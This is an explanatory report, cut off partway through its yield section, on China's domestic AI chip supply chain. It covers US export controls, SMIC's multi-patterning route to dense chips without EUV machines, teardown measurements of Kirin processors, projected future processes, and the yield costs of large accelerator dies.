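# China's domestic AI chip supply chain: making chips without frontier fabrication

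## What is China's domestic chip track, and why was it built?

China's domestic AI chip track is the chain of Chinese companies that design, manufacture and package AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models. It is a substitute for the frontier chain that supplies most of the rest of the world, in which the American company Nvidia designs the accelerators, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and SK Hynix of South Korea supplies much of the memory. Starting in 2019, the US government restricted Chinese access to the frontier chain, first for the telecommunications and electronics maker Huawei and then for the whole country.

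China aims to make its AI chips domestically but still relies on foreign parts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025, found TSMC silicon and Korean memory. Huawei had drawn on stockpiles and smuggled parts. The Chinese supply chain is therefore best understood as a set of replacements for foreign products, each at a different stage of readiness.

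### From design to server

To make an accelerator, engineers first lay out a circuit of billions of transistors using specialized software called electronic design automation (EDA). Most design companies own no factory, so they send the finished layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others.

The foundry works on wafers, silicon discs usually 300 mm across, and builds many copies of the chip on each one. In lithography, the central step, a machine projects light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating. The resulting pattern determines where later machines etch material away or deposit it. The foundry repeats this cycle many times, first for the transistors and then for the levels of metal wiring above them. The Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip that Ahmad and Wagner dissected in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (2026),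 has fourteen levels of wiring.

The wavelength of a machine's light largely determines how fine a pattern it can print. The deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines used for the finest work use 193 nm light, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to China. A foundry without EUV machines has to build its finest patterns through several rounds of printing, deposition and etching, which is called multi-patterning.

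The finished wafer is cut into separate pieces of silicon called dies. Some contain a defect and do not work, and the share that work is called the yield. A large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small one, which matters for accelerators because their dies are among the largest in the industry. Lithography machines also limit die size. Epoch AI puts the maximum at about 850 mm² for a single logic die, the kind that performs the computation.

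A logic die is of little use unless data reaches it quickly, so accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory dies stacked on top of one another. The stacks sit beside the logic die on an interposer, a thin base, usually of silicon, with thousands of tiny connections running through it. Logic, memory and interposer together form the package. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, for example, has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks in one package. LPDDR, the memory normally found in phones and laptops, is cheaper than HBM but moves data more slowly.

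"Chip" can mean either a die or the whole package, so the number of chips a country makes depends on which definition is used. In the production figures below, one chip is one complete package.

Packages then go into servers, and a network connects the servers because a large model needs many accelerators at once. Nvidia's standard system links 72 accelerators in one rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 across 16 racks. Both companies also supply the software that lets developers use the hardware, Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's newer CANN.

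### What a node label means

Foundries sell their manufacturing processes under labels such as "7 nm" or "5 nm", called process nodes. The number was once the length of the transistor's gate, the part that controls the flow of current, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*. Around 2000, simply shrinking transistors became difficult, and engineers found other ways to raise density while the industry kept lowering the number. Transistors sold as 7 nm have gates about 15 nm long. The labels also don't match between companies. According to WikiChip, Intel's 10 nm process was comparable to what other foundries called 7 nm.

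Measured distances are more informative. *The Node Is Nonsense* recommends using the spacing between neighboring gates and the spacing between neighboring metal lines. Multiplying the two gives a rough minimum area for a transistor. But a single distance can still mislead. Ahmad and Wagner found metal lines 32.5 nm apart on N+3, the latest process from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry. The equivalent spacing is 36 nm in the processors Intel currently ships on its newer 18A process. Yet N+3 is about 38% less dense than the densest version of 18A, because density also depends on cell layout and power routing.

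For that reason, the most useful single figure is transistor density. Ahmad and Wagner calculate it by averaging the densities of two common circuit blocks, weighting a simple logic gate at 60% and a flip-flop, which stores one bit, at 40%. They obtain 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter for N+3 and 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, an older 7 nm-class process. TSMC's N3P process, which it will use to make Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, reaches about 224 million by Epoch AI's figures, roughly twice the density of N+3. Two processes with the same density can still differ widely in power consumption, yield and cost.

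### Counting compute in H100-equivalents

Numbers of chips are a poor guide to computing power, since one accelerator may do many times the work of another. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator that began shipping in late 2022. The calculation is:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak arithmetic rate of the chip ÷ peak arithmetic rate of the H100)

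The rates must be for the same kind of arithmetic. Epoch AI uses calculations on 8-bit numbers (FP8), at which the H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as roughly 0.51 of an H100. The older Ascend 910C does not support FP8 natively, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit rate with the H100's, which is 989 trillion operations per second. These are all "dense" rates, which exclude any speed-up from skipping zeros.

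H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed and ignore nearly everything else, including memory bandwidth. Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 that use the same logic dies and therefore have the same score in H100-equivalents. But the 950DT moves 4 terabytes per second to and from its memory, compared with 1.6 for the 950PR, so it is far better suited to the stage when a model writes out its answer piece by piece. The 950DT's memory bandwidth is comparable to that of a whole H100. The choice of measure can also change comparisons between countries. In one Epoch AI forecast for 2028, which assumes that Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output equals about 1% of Nvidia's in arithmetic but 3.2% in memory bandwidth.

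H100-equivalents also leave out networking and software. A thousand accelerators that spend half their time waiting for data from one another count the same as a thousand that never wait. Epoch AI cites measurements in which the same Nvidia rack produced almost five times as much text per second with one program for running models as with another. It judges that the unit currently overstates Huawei's computing power, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. H100-equivalents are still the best common scale available for whole industries. A twentyfold difference between two totals is meaningful, but a difference of 20% or 30% means little.

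### The firms

| Job | Chinese chain | Frontier chain |
|---|---|---|
| Designing accelerators | Huawei, Cambricon | Nvidia |
| Making logic dies | SMIC, Hua Hong | TSMC |
| Making HBM | CXMT, XMC | SK Hynix |
| Building chipmaking machines | Naura, SiCarrier, SMEE | ASML |

Huawei has the largest market share among Chinese chip designers. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designs its chips, including the Kirin line for phones and the Ascend line for AI. Huawei competes for scarce manufacturing capacity with the AI chip specialist Cambricon, Biren, and the chip arms of Alibaba and Baidu.

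SMIC makes the most advanced logic chips in China. Hua Hong, a foundry group long associated with older processes, is a more recent entrant at this level. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction. CXMT is China's largest memory manufacturer. XMC is much smaller, and Epoch AI assumes in its model that XMC produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

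The last row of the table compares companies that make different kinds of machines. ASML makes lithography machines, while frontier chipmakers buy etching and deposition machines from companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. In China, Naura makes etching and deposition machines, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) works on lithography. SiCarrier, a newer Shenzhen toolmaker with reported ties to Huawei, is developing machines for many steps of chipmaking. None of the Chinese companies yet sells an equivalent of ASML's best products.

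### How the restrictions came about

Before the restrictions, few companies had better access to frontier fabrication than Huawei. It accounted for 14% of TSMC's sales in 2019, second only to Apple, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). TSMC began volume production of N7+, its first process with EUV lithography, in the second quarter of 2019, and van Gerven (2019) reported that Huawei was the first to adopt it. TSMC (2019) described demand from "multiple customers", so Huawei was probably not the only N7+ customer, although Ahmad and Wagner say it was. Huawei was also among the first customers for N5, the next major process.

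In May 2019 the US government placed Huawei on the Entity List, which requires anyone exporting American goods to a listed company to get a license. But Huawei could still design chips with American software and have TSMC make them in Taiwan on American equipment. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* announced a rule to close this gap on May 15, 2020. A foundry anywhere in the world now needed a US license to supply a chip made to Huawei's design if certain American machines were used to produce it. Foundries had 120 days to deliver work they had already started.

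TSMC complied at once. On its *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), managers said that the company had accepted no new orders from Huawei since May 15 and did not plan to ship it wafers after September 14. An analyst asked whether anyone could build an advanced factory without American technology within five or ten years. Managers replied that this would be "extremely difficult" and that TSMC was not attempting it.

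The May rule covered only chips of Huawei's own design, so in principle the company could still buy designs from others. The follow-up extended the license requirement to foreign-made chips based on American technology whenever a listed Huawei company was the buyer, an intermediary or the end user (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*). Huawei's flagship phones then used Qualcomm processors without 5G for some time.

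Part of the Chinese effort predates these rules. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that China's Five-Year Plans had already made technological self-reliance a national priority, and the Commerce Department complained in May 2020 of Huawei's "indigenization effort". Until 2020, however, Huawei had strong commercial reasons to prefer TSMC, and afterwards it had to work with SMIC, which lagged well behind at the time.

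On October 7, 2022, the United States widened its restrictions from one company to the whole country. According to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the new rules required licenses to export high-performance computing chips to China, as well as equipment for Chinese factories making certain advanced chips. For logic chips, the threshold was 16 or 14 nm and below with non-planar transistors, the kind all advanced processes use. For DRAM, the memory used in HBM, it was a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial. The rules also barred American citizens and companies from supporting advanced production at certain Chinese factories without a license. The bureau gave military uses of AI and supercomputing as the main reason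 for the rules, and also cited surveillance and human rights abuses.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its accelerators for the Chinese market. The 2022 definition of a restricted chip included the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia could avoid the restriction by slowing those links while leaving arithmetic speed largely unchanged.

Huawei returned to advanced phone chips in September 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, examined the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000s, and concluded that SMIC had made it on a 7 nm-class process, N+2, without EUV machines. TSMC had made the previous Kirin 9000 on its N5 process, so Huawei had gone back a generation in manufacturing, but it now had a domestic source for a flagship phone's processor. The finding established that SMIC could make such chips for sale, but not at what yield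 or cost. A 107 mm² phone die is also much easier to manufacture than an accelerator die several times that size.

A month later, on October 17, 2023, the US government revised its rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes how the new definition of a restricted chip dropped the link-speed test and added a performance-density threshold to prevent further workarounds. This ended legal sales of the A800 and H800, and in February 2024 Nvidia began shipping a much weaker substitute, the H20. The revision also covered more types of manufacturing equipment and gave foundries new checks for spotting restricted Chinese designs. Huawei still obtained roughly $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI.

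On December 2, 2024, the United States restricted sales of HBM to China, extending its export controls to the remaining major component. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists this first among the package's eight main actions. The package also covered 24 more types of manufacturing equipment and added 140 entities to the Entity List, including Chinese toolmakers and chip factories. Chinese firms had anticipated the memory controls and stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks, by Epoch AI's estimate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) names two objectives, to slow China's development of advanced AI for warfare and to impair its development of an "indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". The new controls therefore targeted the domestic track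 that Huawei had needed because of earlier controls. Whether such measures slow the track more than they stimulate it is disputed.

### Two standards for judging the track

China's domestic chip track is well behind the frontier. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic performance of an accelerator that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and Epoch AI puts the lag between the two companies' chips at three to four years. Epoch's median estimates for 2026 are that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power.

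The other way to judge the track is by whether it supplies enough compute to matter to its users. Nvidia's chief executive says the company sold about 4 million accelerators of the H100 generation outside China through October 2025, and Epoch AI finds that this generation made up around 80% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is equivalent, on paper, to more than a fifth of those 4 million accelerators. Ahmad and Wagner similarly argue that Chinese chips can be strategically important without equaling TSMC's, provided they are good enough for phones, networking, security-sensitive work and running AI models.

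This second standard is easier to meet but harder to apply. The 880,000 figure overstates what the Chinese chain could deliver by itself, because it includes many accelerators with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. How much compute is enough also depends on the use, since a ministry that wants a secure chatbot needs far less than a company that wants to train a leading model.

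## How does SMIC make advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet machines?

SMIC uses multi-patterning, which means it prints patterns that are two to four times too coarse for an advanced chip and then multiplies them. Chipmakers used the technique widely in the 2010s, before EUV machines were available. It was never easy, and Intel had trouble when it tried quadruple patterning in volume production of its 10 nm chips, according to *China lines up multi patterning to bypass EUV* in Bits&Chips.

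### The limit on a single exposure

A formula known as the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature a lithography machine can print. For evenly spaced lines it reads:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics collect. In the best DUV machines a layer of water between the last lens and the wafer raises it to 1.35, which is why engineers call them immersion machines. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, from the design of the mask to the light-sensitive coating. Its physical limit is 0.25, according to ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA*, and a foundry in volume production can get down to about 0.28. For an immersion machine that gives:

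half-pitch = 0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

A single exposure can therefore print lines that repeat about every 80 nm. Better masks or coatings cannot bring this pitch below 71 nm, which corresponds to a k1 of 0.25. The finest wires on N+3 repeat every 32.5 nm.

An EUV machine has a smaller numerical aperture, usually 0.33, but its wavelength is fourteen times shorter. The same k1 gives a half-pitch of 11.5 nm, or a pitch of 23 nm. Foundries don't quite reach that in practice. Fred Chen (chentfred), in *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, describes even a 28 nm pitch as challenging with a single EUV exposure. Wires at a 32.5 nm pitch are much easier, since k1 can be as high as 0.40. An EUV machine could in principle print these wires and the breaks in them in a single exposure.

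### From one line to two, and from two to four

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) turns each printed line into two. In round numbers, the foundry proceeds as follows:

1. It prints parallel lines at an 80 nm pitch and etches them into a temporary layer, leaving ridges 20 nm wide. These ridges are the core, or mandrels.
2. It deposits a film 20 nm thick that coats the tops, the sides and the floor between the ridges evenly.
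3. It etches straight down until the film has gone from all flat surfaces. What remains is a thin wall, called a spacer, on each side of every ridge.
4. It removes the ridges. Two spacers now stand where there was one ridge, and they repeat every 40 nm.
5. It etches the pattern of the spacers into the layer below.
6. It prints a second mask, the cut mask, and etches gaps into the lines wherever the circuit needs them to end.

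The last step is necessary because the first five can only produce long, unbroken, parallel lines.

In self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), the foundry treats the spacers from step 4 as a new set of ridges and coats, etches and strips them again. Each printed line becomes four, so a pitch of 80 nm shrinks to 20 nm. Chen, in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, puts the smallest practical pitch for an immersion machine at 19 nm. Much of the precision comes from the deposition and etching machines. The film must be equally thick everywhere, so foundries deposit it one atomic layer at a time.

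For transistors, the spacers mark the silicon that will remain. For wiring, the foundry etches trenches into an insulator and fills them with copper, and the spacers can mark the insulation between trenches.

"Quadruple" refers to the number of lines, and the number of exposures may be higher or lower. Chen describes a patent application that SMIC first filed in China in October 2024, for wires at a pitch of 24 nm. The process uses one mask for the core and up to four more to cut or block parts of the lines. The same five masks would also pattern looser wiring, down to a 38 nm pitch, in other zones of the chip where designers want more freedom over the width and spacing of the wires. The toolmaker SiCarrier has patented a version with three masks, though Chen points out that chip designers using it would have to keep the breaks in the lines well apart. Patents show what a company is considering,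 and neither of these is evidence of a process in production. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that the Kirin 9030 apparently takes at most four exposures per layer.

### How small errors add up

A simpler way to double a pattern is to print and etch every second wire, then the wires in between. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE). However, the gap between neighboring wires then depends on how accurately the machine aligns the second exposure with the first. According to heise online, this overlay accuracy is 1.6 nm on the Twinscan NXT:1800Di, which ASML is allowed to sell to China, and better than 1 nm on the export-restricted NXT:2150i.

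The finest wires in the Kirin 9030 are between 21.5 and 24 nm wide, with roughly 10 nm of insulation between them, so an alignment error of a nanometer or so matters. If SMIC printed neighboring wires in separate exposures, an error of 1.6 nm would narrow the gap on one side of a wire to about 8 nm and widen the gap on the other to more than 11 nm.

Spacers avoid this problem because the thickness of the film sets the distance between the lines, and both lines come from the same exposure. An analysis of N+3 posted on the industry forum SemiWiki describes a hybrid in which the foundry puts a spacer around the first line and prints the second line separately. The spacer keeps the two lines apart even if the second lands too close.

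But every cut mask reintroduces the alignment problem. A cut has to break one wire without damaging its neighbor, and the vertical connections in the next layer have to land on the wires that remain. If the alignment errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Two successive alignments with an error of 1.6 nm each give a combined error of 2.3 nm, and four give 3.2 nm. A process that needs five masks where an EUV process needs one or two has more series of alignments in which errors combine, and it has less room for error to begin with.

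Self-aligned patterning also has its own error, called pitch walking, in which the lines are unevenly spaced. A technical paper by Siemens and the research institute imec examines it among other trade-offs. Suppose the ridges in the example above come out 22 nm wide instead of 20 nm. The spacers on either side of a ridge end up 22 nm apart, while the gap to the next pair shrinks to 18 nm, so the spacing alternates between too wide and too narrow. In quadruple patterning, the spacing depends on the width of the ridge and the thickness of both films. Each extra step also adds another chance of a defect, which lowers yield.

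### What the Kirin 9030 teardown measured

SMIC publishes no dimensions for its processes. The best public figures come from Ahmad and Wagner's June 2026 teardown, which compared the Kirin 9030 with the Helio G99, a MediaTek chip for cheap phones that TSMC makes on N6. They cut thin slices through logic and memory on both chips, in two perpendicular directions, and measured them with a transmission electron microscope.

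The measurements come from a handful of slices, and Ahmad and Wagner advise treating the smallest dimensions as approximate. Their results for N6, a process whose dimensions are fairly well known, give some idea of the error. They measured a spacing of 34 nm between fins, the upright ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current, compared with the usual figure of 33 nm. They measured 43 nm for one wiring layer, where they expected 40 nm.

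A slice through a chip shows the finished pattern but not the steps that made it, so the patterning method had to be inferred. In the processor cores, the distance between pairs of fins alternated between 78 and 88 nm, which would fit an odd scheme with ridges at two different pitches. A slice that missed its target in the graphics processor went through a block of memory, where the fins followed a different sequence. A single grid explained both sequences, with ridges printed every 128 nm and multiplied by four to give a fin every 32 nm.

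The table shows their measurements, with N+2 figures calculated from the percentage changes they report. M0 is the lowest wiring layer, M1 is the next one up, and so on. The last column applies the resolution formula to the lines SMIC would have to print before any multiplication.

| Structure | N+2 pitch | N+3 pitch | TSMC N6 pitch | Patterning on N+3 | k1 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | – | about 32 nm | 34 nm | Quadruple | 0.45 |
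| Gates | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm | Double | 0.40 |
| M0 | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm | Quadruple | 0.45 |
| M1 | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm | Double | 0.27 |
| M2 | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm | Double | 0.28 |
| M3 | 44 nm | 44 nm | 40 nm | Double | 0.31 |
| M4 to M6 | – | 80–82 nm | – | Single | 0.28 |

Ahmad and Wagner infer the patterning method for the fins and for M0 to M2, and the formula supports their inferences. To make M0 by double patterning, SMIC would have to print lines 65 nm apart, at a k1 of 0.23. That is below the physical limit, so M0 needs quadruple patterning. Double patterning is just sufficient for M1 and M2, and M4 to M6 are at the limit of a single exposure. SMIC seems to have accepted the extra work for M0 but shrunk the other layers about as far as it could without moving to the next, more laborious method.

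N+3 is slightly denser than N6, with 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter against 107.7 million, because its standard cells are shorter. Standard cells are the small blocks of fixed height from which designers assemble a logic circuit. They are 228 nm high on N+3 and 240 nm high on N6, while gates are 57 nm apart on both. Density is inversely proportional to cell height times gate spacing, so the difference in height accounts for the whole 5% lead (240 ÷ 228 ≈ 1.05). That lead is barely larger than the measurement error, so it is safest to treat the two processes as equally dense.

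N+2's gates are 63 nm apart and its cells are 252 nm high. By the same arithmetic, it holds about 93 million transistors per square millimeter if nothing else about the cells changed, which makes N+3 about 22% denser. Measurements from photographs of whole chips are fairly consistent with this. One type of processor core hardly changed in design between the Kirin 9020, made on N+2, and the Kirin 9030, yet its area fell by about 22%. Blocks of cache memory shrank by 18%, but that figure somewhat overstates N+3's improvement because memory cells on N+2 were unusually large for a 7 nm-class process.

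SMIC has equaled the density of TSMC's N6, but this doesn't show that it can match EUV lithography without EUV machines, because N6's density never depended on EUV resolution. N6 does use EUV for several layers, as Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* points out, but TSMC didn't use the machines to shrink anything much. N6 kept the pitches of N7, which TSMC had designed for DUV machines, and its 40 nm wires are within reach of double patterning. N5 and its successors do depend on EUV resolution.

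### Adding density through layout

SMIC's pitches are close to their limits, so it gets part of its transistor density by rearranging the inside of each cell. The industry calls this design-technology co-optimization because the foundry and the chip designers have to agree on it.

One way is to use fewer fins per transistor. The first processes with fins used three or four. N+3 and the dense version of N6 both use two, which makes the cell shorter but reduces the current each transistor can drive. Taller fins recover some of that current, but tall, narrow fins are harder to make and more fragile. N+3's fins are about 9.5 times as high as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6. TSMC also offers N6 customers a larger, faster cell with three fins, and designers mix the two cells on one chip. Ahmad and Wagner found only the two-fin cell in the Kirin 9030, which they attribute to SMIC's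 smaller customer base and the limits of Chinese design software.

SMIC also puts contacts over the active gate. These contacts connect a transistor's gate to the wiring above it. On N6, they sit off to the side, over a strip of insulation that takes up room in every cell. On N+3, they sit directly above the working part of the transistor, so the strip can shrink. The slices showed this quite clearly, and it is the only major layout technique in N+3 that N6 lacks.

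Neighboring cells in a row also need electrical isolation from each other. Older processes left a break two gate spacings wide, while N+3 and N6 use a single diffusion break, which is only one gate spacing wide. The narrower break makes a transistor's behavior depend on what lies next to it. SMIC has to control these effects in production and describe them accurately enough for design software to allow for them.

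Huawei is barred from using the leading American chip design tools, so Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities have built their own. Ahmad and Wagner regard the series of Kirin chips made on SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes as proof that these tools work, but they don't consider the tools a full replacement for those of Synopsys and Cadence.

### Narrow wires and 5 nm claims

N+3's lowest wires are closer together than those Intel ships on 18A, but Intel chose the wider spacing. 18A can also make wires 32 nm apart. Intel settled on 36 nm because its processors mainly use large, fast cells, and because 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer. The wiring on the front then carries only signals, so it doesn't need to be as crowded. On N+3, power and signals share the front, and every cell has a 55 nm wide power line along its top and another along its bottom.

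M0 also makes only short connections inside a cell. M2 is the first layer that carries signals between cells, so it does more to determine how many transistors a designer can connect. In the slices, the M0 trenches narrow toward the bottom more than those of M1 and M2, and have a thick foot of the lining material that separates copper from insulator. Some of the narrowing is deliberate because it helps the copper fill the trench, but Ahmad and Wagner attribute its extent to the tight pitch. Intel's transistors are also a newer type, with the gate wrapped all the way around the channel, and a finer M0 pitch does not make up for these disadvantages.

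Similar caution applies to the claim that SMIC has reached 5 nm. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) established that the Kirin 9030 uses N+3, which it described as a denser version of SMIC's 7 nm technology. It judged the process "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights has since reconstructed the full set of masks in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, but it sells the details to subscribers. The public therefore doesn't know the number of masks, which would best indicate how laborious N+3 is.

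Public measurements suggest that SMIC's N+3 process falls short of the 5 nm class mainly in its gate spacing. Figures posted on SemiWiki put the typical wire spacing, or metal pitch, at 36 to 38 nm for 7 nm-class processes and 30 to 32 nm for the 5 nm class, so N+3's 32.5 nm wires nearly qualify as 5 nm. Its gates are still 57 nm apart, as in TSMC's 7 nm generation. A Shanghai group's published plan for a 5 nm process without EUV, which Chen summarized in *CSTIC 2023*, called for wires about 30 nm apart and gates about 50 nm apart. N+3 is about 18% less dense than TSMC's N5.

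### Has the process moved on since?

Huawei launched its Mate 90 phones on October 1, 2026. The most expensive model has a new processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, while the standard Mate 90 still has a Kirin 9030, as Chu (2026) reported in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*. The technology channel Geekerwan had a lab slice the new chip and found two dies bonded together, with the computing circuits on an N+3 die and the cache and external connections on an N+2 die, according to Bùi in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. The analysis firm Kurnal Insights published photographs that show two dies of 120.65 mm² each, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Another analyst identified the same two processes from those photographs. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed either process.

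If the identification is right, SMIC's best process in the autumn of 2026 was the one it had already used in late 2025. Huawei's own figures are compatible with that. Huawei puts the "equivalent" density of the Kirin 9050 Pro at 238 million transistors per square millimeter, up from 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro, and says it achieved the gain at the same process node (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*). The improvement comes from stacking. Huawei must also calculate density differently from Ahmad and Wagner, who found 113.4 million for the process used in the older, unstacked chip.

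Bùi describes N+2 as roughly equal to TSMC's N6, and N+3 as somewhat better than 6 nm-class processes. Based on the measurements, both descriptions are too generous. N+2 has gates 63 nm apart and taller cells, so it is clearly less dense than N6, while N+3 is about as dense as N6.

All of this evidence comes from phone chips, and nothing comparable seems to have appeared for the Ascend accelerators by early December 2026. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, used small test programs to time how long each core of an Ascend 950PR took to reach its memory. The timings fell into two groups, which correspond to the two logic dies in the package. This kind of test can reveal how a chip is organized, but it can't measure the spacing of the gates.

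### N+4, N+5 and the end of flat scaling

Ahmad and Wagner also estimate how much further SMIC could advance. They describe two processes that SMIC has not announced, so these are engineering projections, with each step based on something another company has done.

For N+4, SMIC would start by making the cells shorter. N+3 fits five M0 wires between a cell's two power lines, and going back to four, as on N+2, would cut the cell height from 228 nm to about 198 nm. To fit the transistors into the shorter cell, SMIC would halve the gap between the two types of transistor, as Intel did on Intel 4 and TSMC did on N3. It would also reduce the gate spacing from 57 nm to 54 nm, which Intel achieved without EUV on its 10 nm process.

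A shorter cell makes the wiring harder to print. Fitting the same number of wires across it requires shrinking the M2 pitch to about 35 nm. Double patterning would need a k1 of 0.245 for that, slightly below the physical limit, so M2 becomes a second wiring layer that requires quadruple patterning. The M1 pitch would shrink to 36 nm, which double patterning could theoretically print but with no margin, so M1 would probably need quadruple patterning as well. SMIC could avoid this by spacing M1 at 54 nm, one wire per gate, but designers would have fewer ways to route connections inside the cell.

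A cell height of 198 nm and a gate pitch of 54 nm give 137.8 million transistors per square millimeter, about the density of TSMC's N5, which Huawei was using in 2020. Ahmad and Wagner consider each step plausible, but they expect the steps together to make N+4 slower and more expensive to develop than N+3 was, with less tolerance for error.

N+5 would need a more radical change, with SMIC supplying power from the back of the wafer, as Intel does, and connecting some parts of the transistors from there too. Removing the power lines from the front could reduce the cell height to 170 nm and make the wires slightly easier to make, because the spacing of the M0 wires would widen to about 34 nm. The gate spacing would barely change, to 53 nm. The density would be 163.6 million transistors per square millimeter, similar to the less dense of Intel's two 18A cell types. SMIC would need to learn to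 thin the wafer until the transistors are almost exposed, find and uncover their contacts from behind, align new patterns to them, and build wiring on that side.

| Process | Status | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density (million per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | In products since 2023 | 63 nm | 252 nm | about 93 |
| N+3 | In products since 2025 | 57 nm | 228 nm | 113.4 |
| N+4 | Projection | 54 nm | 198 nm | 137.8 |
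| N+5 | Projection | 53 nm | 170 nm | 163.6 |

Ahmad and Wagner expect further shrinking on a single layer of transistors to become increasingly unattractive beyond N+5. Quadruple patterning can in theory produce lines 19 nm apart, so resolution is not really the obstacle. One obstacle is gate spacing, which has had a practical limit of about 48 nm even at foundries with EUV machines. SMIC therefore has little left to gain from moving gates closer together, and nearly all further density would have to come from shorter cells, which require finer wires, more masks and tighter alignment.

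SMIC's patent application for 24 nm wires suggests how much denser its chips might get. Chen calculates that it would allow a cell 156 nm high, in the same range as cells in TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes. With gates 53 nm apart, and scaled in the same way as the figures above, that comes to about 178 million transistors per square millimeter. TSMC's N3P, at about 224 million, would still be a quarter denser. Chen thinks the application is meant to give designers more freedom in exchange for some density, which he sees as consistent with Huawei's shift from shrinking chip features to shortening signal paths. According to SemiWiki, Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights thought quadruple patterning might get China to 5 nm-class chips, but that EUV machines would be essential to stay competitive after that.

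## What does this route cost in yield, money and power?

The most direct cost of multi-patterning is dead dies, because each extra step is another chance of a defect that ruins one.

### Yield and the size of a die

The simplest yield model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that any defect kills the die it lands on. The share of dies that escape is then:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

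The average number of defects per die is the die's area times the defect density. Yield falls quickly as dies grow, because doubling the area squares the yield. If 70% of small dies work, only 49% of dies twice as large will.

SMIC doesn't publish its defect density. For illustration, Epoch AI assumed that 70% of Kirin 9020 dies work. These are phone dies of 137 mm², or 1.37 cm², which SMIC makes on N+2. Nobody outside the company has measured that 70%, and everything calculated from it is equally hypothetical. It implies:

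defect density = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.26 per cm²

Morgan Stanley forecasts allow a similar estimate for TSMC. Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Build for Future AI Infrastructure*, expect 5.46 million Nvidia B300 accelerators, each with two 850 mm² logic dies, to use 433,000 wafers in 2026. That is about 25 usable dies per wafer, out of roughly 60 that would fit, which implies a yield of about 42% and a defect density of about 0.10 per cm².

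| Die area | Example | Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.10 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | Kirin 9020 | 70% | 87% |
| 400 mm² | Ascend 950, each die | 35% | 67% |
| 665 mm² | Ascend 910C, each die | 18% | 51% |
| 800 mm² | Near the maximum size | 12% | 45% |

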